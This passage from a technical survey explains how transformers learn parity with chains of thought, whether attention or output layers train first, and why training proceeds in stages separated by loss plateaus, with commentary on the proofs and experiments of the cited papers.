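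The model also has a fixed mask, which lets a token attend only to the level directly below it. For k = 8, the model must learn which two of the d inputs each first-level token should attend to. Each second-level token has only four candidates, and the final token has only two, both of which it needs, so it has nothing to learn. Lyu and colleagues call this a "pretrained" mask because pretraining gives a model useful structure before fine-tuning, though they acknowledge that no pretraining produced it. The mask specifies in advance how many levels the solution has and which tokens belong to each, but not which tokens form a pair. They also extend the analysis to a serial chain, with a weaker mask that lets each step attend to all the inputs and the latest result.

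**The separation condition.** For a token with two correct inputs on the level below, let ξ be the attention-weighted average of that level, c the correct value of the token given that level, and yⱼ the j-th token there. Lyu and colleagues show that the gradient depends on

γⱼ = (2/(k − 1)) · ψ′(ξ) · c · yⱼ.

The separation condition requires the average of γⱼ to be larger for the two correct inputs than for any other token on that level. When this holds, training shifts attention towards those two inputs. For first-level tokens in parity, while attention is still uniform, the average is 4/((k − 1)d) for the two correct inputs and zero for the rest.

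Their training rule uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every weight moves by η however small its gradient is. After s steps of reinforcement learning, each correct input has an attention weight of

(1/2) / (1 + (D/2 − 1) exp(−2ηs)),

where D is the number of tokens on the level below. For D = 64, one step with η = 5 raises it from 1.6% to 49.9%.

**Learning the whole chain at once.** In the reinforcement learning setup, each step has its own reward, which compares the step's token with the value that would be correct *given the tokens the model has just generated*, even if those are wrong. A second-level token can therefore be rewarded for correctly combining two wrong first-level tokens. Lyu and colleagues also credit each step only with its own reward, leaving out the rewards of later steps. They prove that under these conditions one update teaches the model the whole chain.

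The theorem uses exact averages, so it doesn't account for how weak the signal for the upper levels can be. With even attention, a first-level token is +1 with an average probability of only 1/d. For d = 64, nearly all these tokens are −1, and the second level can learn which ones matter only from the rare samples in which they differ. For k = 8, this makes the gap in the separation condition about a ninth of what it would be if the first-level tokens were fair coin flips. The smaller gap doesn't affect the sign rule, but noise from a finite sample could matter. Lyu and colleagues leave finite samples to future work.

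In supervised training without teacher forcing, the model reads its own output, but its labels come from the one correct chain for the original input. Lyu and colleagues prove that the model needs one update for each level of the tree. For k = 32, the tree takes five updates, whereas a serial chain has 31 links.

In this setup, the model outputs whichever of +1 and −1 is more likely. At the first update, attention is even, so every first-level token is computed from the same average and they all come out equal. Shifting the second level's attention among these identical tokens changes nothing, so the second level's gradient is exactly zero. Once the first level is correct, its tokens differ and the second level can learn, but the third still can't.

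This proof does not need Kim and Suzuki's filter, perhaps because turning each result into +1 or −1 has a similar effect. In their unfiltered experiment, the model passed on intermediate values without rounding them, so later levels received small, misleading gradients from the start.

| Training method | Each step reads | Each step is compared with | Learning of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, teacher forcing | Correct earlier steps | The correct chain | All steps at once |
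| Supervised, no teacher forcing | The model's own steps | The correct chain | One step after another |
| Reinforcement learning, step rewards | The model's own steps | The correct continuation of those steps | All steps at once |
| Reinforcement learning, final reward | The model's own steps | Only the final answer | Very little signal |

Lyu and colleagues note that the difference does not come from reinforcement learning as such, and show that step rewards based on the fixed correct chain can also produce step-by-step learning. Random sampling matters too, because if the reinforcement learner always wrote its most likely token, the first-level tokens would again be identical and the upper levels would receive no gradient, however well designed the reward was.

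When the final answer is the only reward, the expected reward is the correlation between the model's final token and the true parity. The intermediate steps have no labels, so this is the same kind of average that fails when a model trains on answers alone. Lyu and colleagues prove that the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a variance of at most M/H, where M bounds the size of the model's gradients and H is the number of possible targets. If any subset of the d positions could be the relevant one, H is 2ᵈ, or about a billion for d = 30. The bound is weaker when the number of relevant positions, k, is known and small, because H is then smaller. With 64 positions, H is 4.4 billion for k = 8 but only 2,016 for k = 2.

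### Taking the steps away again

All these models need the chain of intermediate steps every time they answer. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can first learn parity with the steps, then learn to answer directly as training removes them one by one.

The one-layer transformer has no softmax. Its output at each position is σ(s), where s is a weighted sum of the symbols up to that position, now written as 0 and 1. The fixed function σ zigzags between 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones, so σ(s) is the parity of the relevant symbols if they have weight 1 and all others have weight 0. Training changes only the weights in the sum, and the algorithm rounds them to whole numbers after each phase.

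With relevant positions 1, 2 and 4, the input 01010 again has the chain 0, 1, 0. In the first phase, the model trains on the full chain with teacher forcing. In the second, the first 0 is gone, and the model has to write the 1 directly after the input. In the third, only the final 0 remains. The weights at the last input position change as follows:

| Phase | What the model must write after the input | Weights |
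|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbol 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Parity of symbols 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | Parity of symbols 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 |

Each phase is easy because the model has already learned most of what it needs in the previous one. At the start of phase 2, the model outputs symbol 1. This output is too low by the value of symbol 2 if symbol 1 is 0, and too high by the same amount if symbol 1 is 1. Just above a whole number, σ slopes up in the first case and down in the second. The gradient multiplies the error by this slope, so the signs cancel and the gradient pushes the weights toward adding symbol 2 in both cases. If training had begun with the final answer, no single symbol would have correlated with it.

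When k of the d positions are relevant, the theorem requires on the order of d³ examples per phase, up to a logarithmic factor, and on the order of d gradient steps. With high probability over the training data, the final model is correct on every input.

It is less clear that the model internalizes its own chain of thought. The position that gives the final answer receives only the original input, not the chain tokens. It also uses different weights from those that produce the later steps of the chain in phase 1. Tsilivis and colleagues note that the special initialization they use for the explicit chain is unnecessary for the final result. The proof requires a curriculum of targets, each longer than the last by one symbol, which the chain of thought naturally provides.

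Their experiments use standard transformers, which also have to learn the feedforward network. The task was to predict the final state after 15 to 25 steps, for example the value of a counter that wraps around at n. When n = 2, this is parity. Training failed on final states alone but succeeded with a chain of thought. Gradually removing the chain often produced models that answered directly, even with a single layer.

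These models were less reliable than those that kept the chain. Far fewer runs reached 95% accuracy on inputs whose symbols had an unusual sum, and in the examples shown, accuracy on such inputs fell as training removed more of the chain. The theorem does not predict this loss. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to σ, which is fixed and therefore correct on any input, whereas a trained network may learn a rule that works only for typical sums.

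Removing the steps gradually may not be necessary. In another experiment, a single model was trained on chains of all lengths at once, with a hint in each example about how long the answer should be. It could learn both to write out the full chain and to answer directly.

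## Does the attention layer or the output layer learn first?

In several proofs about chains of thought, the output rule is fixed in advance and only the attention layer is trained. When a model has to learn both, the output layer usually changes first, because the attention layer has no gradient while all tokens have the same score. Han and Ghoshdastidar analyze this fully for one simple language. The model can learn that language with a single gradient step on the attention layer, but only if that step is very large and follows a step on the output layer.

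### The occurrence language

The language, introduced earlier, consists of all strings that contain a symbol s. The learner knows the alphabet of d symbols but not which of them is s. Each symbol in a string is uniformly random, and after each one the string ends with probability 1/(d − 1), so there is no limit on length. This ending probability makes a random string contain s with probability exactly 1/2. For d = 50, the average length is 49 symbols, and about 1.6% of strings are longer than 200.

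The model ignores positions, so each symbol i has one attention score αᵢ and one token score βᵢ wherever it stands. If i occurs Cᵢ times in a string w, its occurrences together get the attention weight

γᵢ = Cᵢ exp(αᵢ) / (C₁ exp(α₁) + … + C_d exp(α_d)),

and the output is

f(w) = β₁γ₁ + … + β_dγ_d − 1.

The target y is +1 for strings that contain s and −1 for the others, and the loss is the average of (f − y)²/2. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5. The ideal weights given earlier set β_s to 2 and all other token scores to zero, and put nearly all the attention on s.

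### Training only one layer

Suppose the token scores are frozen, and let s be the symbol with the lowest score, β_s. If β_s is at least 1, the output is never negative, and the model is wrong about the strings without s. If β_s is below 1, inserting copies of s into any string z without s changes the output from f(z) to a weighted average of f(z) and β_s − 1, which is negative. So if the model rejects z, it also rejects every string made by inserting copies of s into z. Han and Ghoshdastidar derive a loss of at least 1/32 for any attention scores, and their argument implies that the model misclassifies at least 6% of strings.

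If the attention scores are frozen instead, some symbol s has the lowest score. In a string with more than d other symbols, a single s gets less than 1/(d + 1) of the attention. Its presence should raise the output by 2, from −1 to 1, but if β_s is below d + 1, s adds less than 1. If β_s is at least d + 1, the output for the one-symbol string s is at least d, but the target is 1. With the scores frozen, the proven minimum loss is 1/864.

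The real loss can be much higher than this. For uniform attention, the formulas in the proof give the best output layer exactly. With d = 50, s has a token score of 13.3, every other symbol has 0.75, and the loss is 0.37. This model accepts a string only if s makes up more than about 2% of it, so it wrongly rejects a string of 60 symbols that contains s only once. In the experiments, training only the output layer reached 86% accuracy, about what this rule gives.

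Part of this failure comes from the squared error. Under uniform attention, token scores of 2 for s and 0.999 for everything else classify every string of up to 1,000 symbols correctly. But the output is then −0.001 for every string without s, and squared error penalizes such a small margin almost as much as a wrong answer.

More heads can make up for frozen attention. With d heads, each fixed on a different symbol, the output layer only has to select the right head. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that, for some constant c, up to c√d heads are too few if the norm of the output weights is at most d^(1/4). For large d, the constant in their proof is about 0.0145, so the result rules out two heads only when there are at least about 19,000 symbols. The norm condition is also more restrictive than they suggest. They call it unrestrictive because all the solutions they know have a norm of at most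 2, but in those solutions the attention already singles out s. When it doesn't, the output layer needs large weights. In the example with d = 50, the best output layer has a norm of about 14, but the condition allows at most 2.7.

### Attention first

In feedforward networks, one gradient step on the input layer followed by training the output layer is often enough. The analogous plan for a transformer is one attention step from uniform attention, then output training to the end. To see why this fails, consider the direction in which gradient descent moves an attention score:

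−∂L/∂αᵢ = the average of (y − f) γᵢ (βᵢ − β̄),

where β̄ is the string's average token score, weighted by attention. If all token scores are equal, the last factor is zero and attention does not move at all. If they are random, attention does move, but the direction depends on which symbols happened to start with high scores.

The proof fixes the starting token scores and computes, for each symbol i, how much the step would change αᵢ if i were the target. These changes sum to zero over the d symbols, so for at least one target, the step does not raise the target's own attention score. No output layer can then bring the loss below 1/6912.

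That floor is only about 0.00014, so the theorem rules out a perfect fit but not a very good one. In experiments with d = 50, this plan averaged 76% accuracy with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so the result depended heavily on the random start. It also did worse than training the output layer alone, so the misdirected attention step did harm. The theorem covers only a single attention step and leaves open what a long attention phase followed by output training would achieve.

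### Output, attention, output

The plan that works starts with all weights at zero and has three phases.

1. **One output step, with step size η₁.** The output is −1 for every string at the start, which is already correct for strings without s. Only the accepted strings contribute to the gradient, and s is overrepresented in them. For d = 50, it gets 4% of the attention on average, and every other symbol gets about 2%. All token scores rise, but that of s rises about twice as much, which leaves a gap of η₁/(d − 1).
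2. **One attention step, with step size η₂.** The token score of s is now above average, so its attention score rises and the others fall.
3. **Output training to the end, with step size 1.** The token score of s moves to about 2 and the others to about 0.

The theorem guarantees a loss of at most ε if η₁ is below (d − 1)/2,

η₂ > (20(d − 1)²/η₁) · ln(8d/ε),

and the third phase has at least 4d ln(16d/ε) steps. For d = 50, ε = 0.01 and η₁ = 24, the first step gives s a token score of 0.96 and all others 0.47. The attention step then needs a step size above roughly 21,000. It gives each s at least 40,000 times the attention weight of any other symbol. The third phase takes about 2,260 steps.

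Under these conditions, the model needs the third phase even to classify strings correctly. A token score of 0.96 gives an output of at most −0.04, so the model still rejects every string after the second phase. In the experiments, accuracy was already 100% by then because the first step was larger, about 33 in the theorem's units, while the theorem allows at most 24.5. That step raised the token score of s to 1.33 and left the others at 0.65.

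Han and Ghoshdastidar also prove a version for random samples. This version requires on the order of d log d strings for the first two phases and (log d)/ε fresh strings for the third, and they do not know whether fewer would suffice. For d = 50, d ln d is about 200, but the constants in the proof raise the requirement to tens of millions of strings, far more than the 12,500 used in the experiments.

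### What "one step" means

A step size of 21,000 is far outside ordinary practice. It is this large largely because the proof replaces a factor that is about 0.90 for d = 50 with 1/20, so that one formula covers every alphabet. Using 0.90 instead lowers the threshold to about 1,200. The experiments succeeded with an attention step of 500, or 1,000 in the theorem's units.

Even a step size of 500 is very large. Joint training in the same experiments used a step size of 1, so the single attention step moved the attention scores as far as 500 ordinary steps would if the gradient stayed constant. Under joint training, attention began to move noticeably around step 31 and was nearly saturated by step 127. The theorem therefore shows that one gradient, measured while attention is still uniform, already points in the right direction once the token scores differ. It does not show that attention learns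 quickly. The one-step theorem for sparse XOR is similar and uses an even larger step size.

That theorem also shows that the output layer doesn't always have to learn first. Attention needs an informative output layer, but the designer can specify that layer instead of training it. The theorem uses a fixed output rule, which gives attention a useful gradient from the start.

### Six tasks

Han and Ghoshdastidar compared joint training with five other plans on six tasks, with 50 random starts each. In OR, a string belongs to the language if it contains at least one of two unknown symbols, and in AND it must contain both. In the in-context bigram task, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In single-location regression, the answer depends on one token, whose position varies. The table gives test accuracy, except in the last column,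 which gives test loss.

| Training plan | Occurrence | OR | AND | Even pairs | In-context bigrams | Single-location regression (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 50% | 50% | 94% | 51% | 2% | 0.50 |
| Output only | 86% | 85% | 75% | 50% | 16% | 0.48 |
| Attention step, then output | 76% | 75% | 91% | 50% | 26% | 0.43 |
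| Output step, then attention step | 100% | 78% | 87% | 50% | 100% | 0.28 |
| Output step, attention step, output | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 0.01 |

Joint training learned all six tasks, and the three-phase plan matched it on five. The even pairs test reused the training strings, so that column measures fit rather than generalization.

The exception is AND, which a single head cannot recognize because its output for two strings joined together is a weighted average of its outputs for the parts. If it rejects a string with only the first target symbol and another with only the second, it also rejects the joined string, which contains both. Han and Ghoshdastidar therefore used four heads. They also took 1,250 attention steps instead of one, because one step did not get the heads to attend to different targets.

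Joint training ended with one head attending to each target symbol. With the three-phase plan, the first head also attended to its target, but in many runs the second gave its target little more attention than the irrelevant symbols. A plausible reason is that the output layer stays frozen for all 1,250 attention steps, so it cannot adapt once the first head has settled. When all weights started at zero, the heads stayed identical and accuracy was only 68%.

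This does not explain why attention-only training did so well on AND. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that, with four heads, the random output weights of some head may already favour a target symbol, which gives attention a useful gradient. But the starting weights also had a standard deviation of 1 for AND, compared with 0.1 for occurrence and OR. With token scores as small as those for occurrence and OR, no attention pattern can lift the output above zero, so attention-only training could not succeed on those two tasks. The larger starting weights could therefore explain part of the difference on AND. Running the occurrence task with a standard deviation of 1 would help separate the two explanations.

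### Is attention slow or fast in even pairs?

In Huang and colleagues' theorem on even pairs, attention moves only at order η²t² in the first phase, while the first-position token scores move at order ηt. When those scores reach about 0.04 in the hand calculation, the gap in W for strings of three symbols is still only 0.0001. Their claim that attention grows rapidly in this phase therefore only seems to contradict the points above.

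"Rapidly" makes sense compared with the second phase, in which attention hardly changes. Attention also speeds up as the token scores grow, because its gradient is proportional to the differences between them. In the occurrence language, the lead of s also grows linearly in t for token scores and quadratically for attention scores. From a zero start with small steps and d = 50, s leads by about 0.02ηt in token score and about 0.0004(ηt)² in attention score.

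When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both layers jointly on even pairs, the output layer led only briefly. Attention then grew as fast as the output layer and reached its final level first. However, they measured attention by how well the best linear classifier could separate the attention layer's outputs, and a very small change in attention can be enough to make those outputs separable.

### Evidence from other tasks

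*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) tested which layer has to learn first by freezing parts of a two-layer transformer, although Han and Ghoshdastidar write that earlier work on induction heads did not explore this question. Its sequences imitate the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that each sequence has a few trigger letters, each always followed by the same letter within that sequence. The letter that follows a trigger changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the trigger and copy what came after it.

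When Bietti and colleagues froze the output matrix for the first 300 iterations, the attention matrices learned nothing in that time. But the output matrix learned the right associations even while attention was random and nearly uniform. This is possible because the correct letter always appears earlier in the sequence, so it is overrepresented there, just as s is overrepresented in accepted strings. It was also easier to learn the second attention layer before the first than after it. In a simplified setup, Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps, on the output matrix, then the second attention layer, then the first attention layer, produce the induction head.

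An older experiment removes the early signal to check whether attention still develops. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) studies translation models that combine attention with a recurrent network. It argues that such a model first learns which input words go with which output words while attention is uniform, and that this knowledge then directs attention. To test this, Snell and colleagues had a model copy sentences that were all permutations of the same 40 words. Because every input contained every word, counting which words occur together could not show which input word matched which output word. Training sometimes failed, although the model is well able to copy. When each sentence used 40 words out of a possible 60, all 20 runs succeeded. The early signal therefore helps strongly but is not strictly required, since some runs succeeded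 without it.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the output layer learns first when both layers are trained jointly. The model decides whether a text of fixed length contains both of two target words. Every text also contains one common word, comparable to "the". The key, query and value matrices are separate and trained from random weights, which makes the model closer to a real transformer than most in this theory. In the first phase, the output layer learns to classify every training text correctly while attention stays close to its starting state. In the second phase, both layers change together and enlarge the margin.

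The model can answer correctly with uniform attention, though, because it adds up the attention outputs at all positions, which makes its output the sum of the words' scores. A score of 2 for each target word, −3 for the common word and 0 for the rest gives 1 if both targets are present and a negative number otherwise. The delay in attention also depends partly on the starting weights. The key and query matrices both start small, and the attention scores change at a rate proportional to the square of that size.

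Two papers on sudden drops in the loss also identify attention as the part that learns slowly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found that intervening on attention significantly changed how long the loss stayed flat. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that, with an intervention on attention, a model learned a task made up of sparse parities almost at once.

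*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares how fast the final linear layer, or readout, and the representation produced by all the earlier layers learn during grokking, in which a model fits its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. On modular addition, composition of permutations and sparse parity, the readout adapted faster than the representation, but the representation was improving all along. Depending on the task and the architecture, about 5% to 50% of the representation's improvement on test data came before test accuracy began to rise.

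This supports the output-first order only loosely, because the representation includes the feedforward layers as well as attention. In the occurrence language, the output layer first learns that s is more common in accepted strings, which is true of the whole distribution, whereas in Chou and colleagues' grokking experiments, the fast readout first adapts to the particular training examples. This bias fades only as the representation improves.

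## Why does learning come in stages separated by plateaus?

Attention lagging behind the output layer can explain one slow start, but many loss curves have several plateaus. The loss barely moves for a long time, drops within relatively few steps, and flattens again at a lower level. Such a drop after a plateau is called abrupt learning. Unlike grokking, it also happens when every training batch is new, so training and test loss fall together.

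The stages of such a curve differ from the phases of a convergence proof. A stage ends when the model has learned one more piece of the task, which is visible in the loss curve even without a proof. The first phase of the even pairs proof, by contrast, ends while the model still accepts every string.

### The time it takes to leave a saddle

The simplest model with a plateau multiplies two numbers, u and v, and is trained to output 1. Its loss is ½(1 − uv)². The gradient is zero at u = v = 0, because changing one factor has no effect while the other is zero. This point is a saddle rather than a minimum, since the loss falls if u and v move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move with opposite signs.

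Suppose both numbers start at a small value α. Under gradient flow they stay equal, and their product p satisfies

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), with p = α² at the start.

While the product p is small, it grows exponentially, but it is still too small for this growth to change the loss much. p reaches 1/2 after about ln(1/α) units of time, which is 4.6 for α = 0.01 and 9.2 for α = 0.0001. The rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes 2.2 units of time in both cases. A smaller starting value therefore lengthens the plateau but does not slow the drop in loss that follows.

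A second product with its own two weights and a target of 1/4 adds another stage. With α = 0.01, the first product is halfway to its target at time 4.6 and the second at time 15.6. In between, the loss stays near 0.03 because training has reached another saddle, where the first product is correct and the second is still almost zero. Moving from one saddle to the next is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The product with the larger target is learned first because a product's early growth rate is proportional to its target.

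Noise in the gradient can help training leave a saddle, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the time spent near saddles can still dominate training. Escape takes longer in deeper networks. With three factors that start at 0.01, it takes about 100 units of time, compared with 4.6 for two factors, because the gradient of each factor is the product of two small numbers. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the origin of a deep network as a high-order saddle of this kind, which an analysis based on second derivatives can miss.

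### Gradual rank increase

Attention layers contain products like these, since the key matrix multiplies the query matrix and the value matrix multiplies the output matrix. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) extends the two-number calculation to nonlinear models that depend on their weights only through products uᵢvᵢ. A transformer has this form if all its attention matrices are diagonal and only those matrices are trained.

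They prove that when all weights start at a scale α close to zero, training proceeds in stages that each last a time of order log(1/α). During a plateau, every inactive pair of weights grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the slope of the loss with respect to the pair's product. The plateau ends when the first pair reaches a visible size. The loss then falls in a time that does not depend on α, and the model settles near a new stationary point, where new slopes set the rates for the next plateau. Each stage activates at most one new product. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its nonzero entries, so each stage raises the rank of at most one head's key-query or value-output product, and by at most one.

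The theorem assumes that no two pairs finish a race at the same time and that each stationary point is a strict minimum for the weights already active. The second condition excludes classifiers whose weights keep growing towards a max-margin direction.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary vision transformers and GPT-2 with Adam. The change in the attention matrices since the start of training had low rank, and this rank rose gradually. In the vision experiments that varied the scale of the initial weights, smaller weights made the effect stronger. These measurements support the claim that rank grows gradually, but they do not show that each increase in rank ends a plateau in the loss.

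### Stages on Markov chains

With data from Markov chains, researchers can identify what a model has learned on each plateau. An n-gram model gives the probabilities of the next token based on the previous n − 1 tokens. A bigram model uses one previous token, and a unigram model uses only the overall frequency of each token. In an *in-context* n-gram task, each sequence comes from a different, randomly drawn n-gram model, so the transformer cannot memorize the probabilities and has to estimate them from the sequence itself.

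The k-gram estimator does this by finding earlier places with the same last k − 1 tokens and counting what came next. After aabbabaab, these estimators give different probabilities for another *a*:

| Estimator | What it counts | Probability of *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 5 of the 9 tokens are *a* | 56% |
| Bigram | 2 of the 3 earlier b's precede an *a* | 67% |
| Trigram | 1 of the 2 earlier ab's precedes an *a* | 50% |

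Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on in-context bigrams. The models first gave all tokens equal probability, then came close to the unigram estimator, stayed there for a long time, and quickly switched to the bigram estimator. On trigram data they went through four stages, from uniform predictions to unigrams, bigrams and trigrams. The evidence for these stages is good because the study compared the models' predictions with those of each estimator and did not rely only on the height of the plateaus. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports that nested grammars also produce stages that begin with such short-range statistics.

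The unigram solution may delay learning of the bigram solution. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains whose token frequencies carried no useful information, the models learned bigrams much faster, even when tested on the original data. However, changing the chains may also have changed the strength of the bigram signal.

Their calculation for a simplified model with linear attention shows how the detour can arise. The correct solution needs a first layer that looks one token back and a second layer that matches tokens. The first gradient step starts to build the second layer, but it moves the first layer mainly towards the current token. If the second layer is still nearly uniform, the two layers together compute the unigram estimator. Only the second gradient step makes the previous token dominant in the first layer. In experiments, though, this simplified model spent little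 or no time at the unigram solution. The calculation therefore explains why training heads towards the unigram solution better than why transformers stay there so long.

### Why a shorter context can stall training

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains the plateaus by showing that the gradient is nearly zero at k-gram estimators that use too little context. Suppose the true probability of *a* is 40% after ab and 80% after bb, and both pairs are equally common. A bigram estimator uses only the final b and predicts 60%, which is 20 points too high after ab and 20 points too low after bb. If the effect of each weight on the prediction also depends only on the last token, a small change in the weights moves both predictions equally. The improvement in one case then cancels the damage in the other, so the gradient is zero.

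To do better, the model needs a head that retrieves the second-to-last token and a later layer that uses it. At the bigram solution in the paper, this head's value matrix and the weights that would read its output are both zero, so changing only one of them has no effect, just as with u and v.

The theorem concerns a simplified two-layer transformer. Its first-layer heads attend by position alone, the second layer has a fixed value matrix, and the loss is the population cross-entropy. For sequences of length T and attention scores of scale c, the size of the gradient at a k-gram solution is at most of order

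√c · E + T √c e^(−c),

where E is the mean squared error of the k-gram estimate. Both terms vanish as T grows if c grows in proportion to it, so these solutions are "near-stationary" points.

The paper states that the first term decays exponentially in T, but E should fall only like 1/T, because a frequency estimated from N observations has a mean squared error of order 1/N. The conclusion about the limit still holds, but the bound is much weaker at realistic lengths. The paper's own experiment showed clear plateaus even though its sequences had 32 tokens from an alphabet of five, which gives a bigram estimate only about six earlier matches on average.

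Varre and colleagues analyze points in the loss landscape, but their theorem does not show that training reaches these points, how long it takes to leave them, or in what order it visits them. Under certain assumptions, an estimator that uses only the second-to-last token is also near-stationary, and in their random trigram data that token is as informative as the last one. In the experiment, however, both first-layer heads attended to the previous token on the intermediate plateau, and one later shifted to the token two positions back.

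### Heads that compete and then specialize

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, study a Markov chain in which some past positions matter more than others. They divide the past positions into groups and draw the next token from

softmax(A₁z₁ + A₂z₂ + A₃z₃).

Here zₖ is the average of the one-hot token vectors in group k, and Aₖ is a matrix that turns this average into a score for each possible next token. The matrices are the same for every sequence, so the model can store them in its weights. One attention layer with one head per group is enough. In the main experiment, the last 12 positions are split into three consecutive groups of four. From the nearest group to the farthest, the sizes of the matrices have the ratio 2.89 : 1.7 : 1, so the nearest group has the most influence.

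The heads do not divide this work from the start, although they could. After 60 training steps, all three heads attended mainly to the first group, which the authors call the competitive phase. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. They call this later period the cooperative phase. At each stage, the model's predictions were close to those of the true formula restricted to the groups learned so far, so the model learned each group's matrix together with its attention pattern.

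The way the heads finally divide the groups is itself an implicit bias, because other solutions give the same predictions. With two groups of one position each, for example, the heads could give the two positions weights of (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) and use the matrices 2A₁ − A₂ and 2A₂ − A₁. Their predictions would be exactly the same as with one head per position. Training still ended with separate patterns whenever the groups did not overlap.

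Yüksel and colleagues also varied the task to see what determines the order of learning. When the most distant group had the largest matrix, the model learned it first, so the order follows importance rather than distance. When all the matrices had the same size, the model learned one pattern first by chance and then the other two together. The stages also appeared with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with fresh data at every step, and in two-block transformers.

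### The regression version

The proofs replace this task with a regression problem. The input tokens are now independent of each other, each group is a single position, and the target is A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + A₃x₃ plus noise. Attention scores depend only on position. Head k has a value matrix Vₖ and gives position i an attention weight sₖᵢ. Apart from the constant noise, the population squared loss is then

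½ Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ − Σₖ sₖᵢVₖ‖²,

where Aᵢ is zero for irrelevant positions. Learning has become a tensor factorization problem. The target is a stack of matrices, one per position, and each head can add one matrix to the stack, scaled at each position by its attention weight. The reduction needs token vectors that are uncorrelated across positions and have the same variance in every direction. The later theorems also need the matrices Aᵢ to be orthogonal to each other and to have different sizes m₁ > m₂ > m₃.

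This form gives the height of each plateau. In the simulation, the sizes are 2.89, 1.7 and 1, so the squared error starts at 12.2, the sum of their squares. It drops to 3.9 once the heads represent A₁, to 1 once they also represent A₂, and to 0 at the end.

The competition stage starts with zero value matrices and uniform attention over T positions, so every head receives the same gradient. The value matrices move first, towards the sum of the Aᵢ. Attention then changes at order t² in training time t, and the first position gains the most attention because its gain depends on m₁². Yüksel and colleagues prove that h identical heads converge to the first position with value matrix A₁/h each, provided they start with no preference for another position. Heads that start within ε of each other stay close to this path for a time of order log(1/ε).

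As in sparse XOR, heads that start out identical stay identical. A simplified transformer whose attention weights all started at zero learned only the first pattern. With small random differences in the starting weights, the model reached the later stages, but it took longer when the differences were smaller.

The point where all heads represent A₁ is a saddle. To leave it, one head has to learn A₂ and move its attention to the second position. Its value matrix changes before its attention does, so it temporarily applies part of A₂ to the wrong token. The other heads cooperate by cancelling this error. For example, if the moving head has learned 0.5A₂ but still gives the first position 80% of its attention, the error is 0.4A₂, and the best response of two other heads is to add −0.2A₂ each. This correction fades as the moving head's attention shifts to the second position. The same negative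 components appeared in the simplified transformer, which supports the theory better than the existence of stages alone.

The equations also allow a rough estimate of the escape time. Let s be the departing head's attention to the second position and v the amount it has learned in the direction of A₂. While s is small,

dv/dt ≈ m₂s and ds/dt ≈ 2m₂s²v.

If s starts at ε, solving these gives an escape time of about 0.9/(m₂ε). For m₂ = 1.7, this is about 50 when the leftover attention starts at 1% and about 500 when it starts at 0.1%. As ε shrinks, the escape time grows much faster than the log(1/α) in the two-number example, because the softmax responds very little when one token already has nearly all the weight. The escape time is also longer for less important positions, which fits the slow third stage in the simulation.

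### How much of the staircase is proved

For the cooperative phase, Yüksel and colleagues start from an idealized configuration near the saddle and assume that the other heads adjust instantly. They prove that the departing head then converges to the second position and to A₂, and a similar theorem covers each later head. Both theorems require the head to start with a slight lead in the right direction and some attention on a position that no head has converged to yet. They also assume that the head never returns to the first position, without deriving this from the starting conditions.

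| Behaviour | Regression version | Transformers on the Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| All heads learn the strongest pattern first | Proved for identical heads, and for a limited time for similar ones | Observed |
| One head leaves for the next pattern | Proved from idealized starting points, with the other heads adjusting instantly | Observed |
| The other heads compensate | Derived and simulated | Observed in a simplified transformer |
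| All stages follow from one ordinary start | Simulated | Observed |

Another theorem shows that the full system stays near this idealized path for a time proportional to log(1/μ), where μ is the initial mismatch between the two. But for a given μ, the time guaranteed by the proof shrinks in proportion to ε² when the departing head has only a fraction ε of its attention elsewhere. To cover an escape that takes a time of order 1/ε, μ would have to be around exp(−1/ε³), ignoring constants, or e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for ε = 0.1. Real heads are nowhere near that close to the ideal. The best evidence that these results together describe the full system is therefore numerical. Solutions of the simplified equations, started at the beginning of the second and third stages, closely followed the full simulation.

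### Data size and the length of plateaus

Models trained on less data stop at earlier stages. When Yüksel and colleagues reduced the number of training sequences, the best model from each run used fewer groups. With 600 sequences, the model attended mostly to the first two groups and very little to the third, even after it had begun to overfit. Those sequences contain 12,000 tokens to predict, while the three matrices have 7,500 entries, so the weakest group may be hard to distinguish from noise. Stopping early can then help, because it keeps a simpler predictor that uses only the patterns the data can support.

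More training data can also make a plateau last for more training steps. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) describes a task in which a transformer first learns an average over K possible answers, and its loss plateaus at log K. The length of the plateau grew roughly as the training set size to the power 1.2, so going from 3,000 to 36,000 examples would make it about 20 times longer. Most of these results come from a single random seed, and where several seeds were run, the results varied widely between them.

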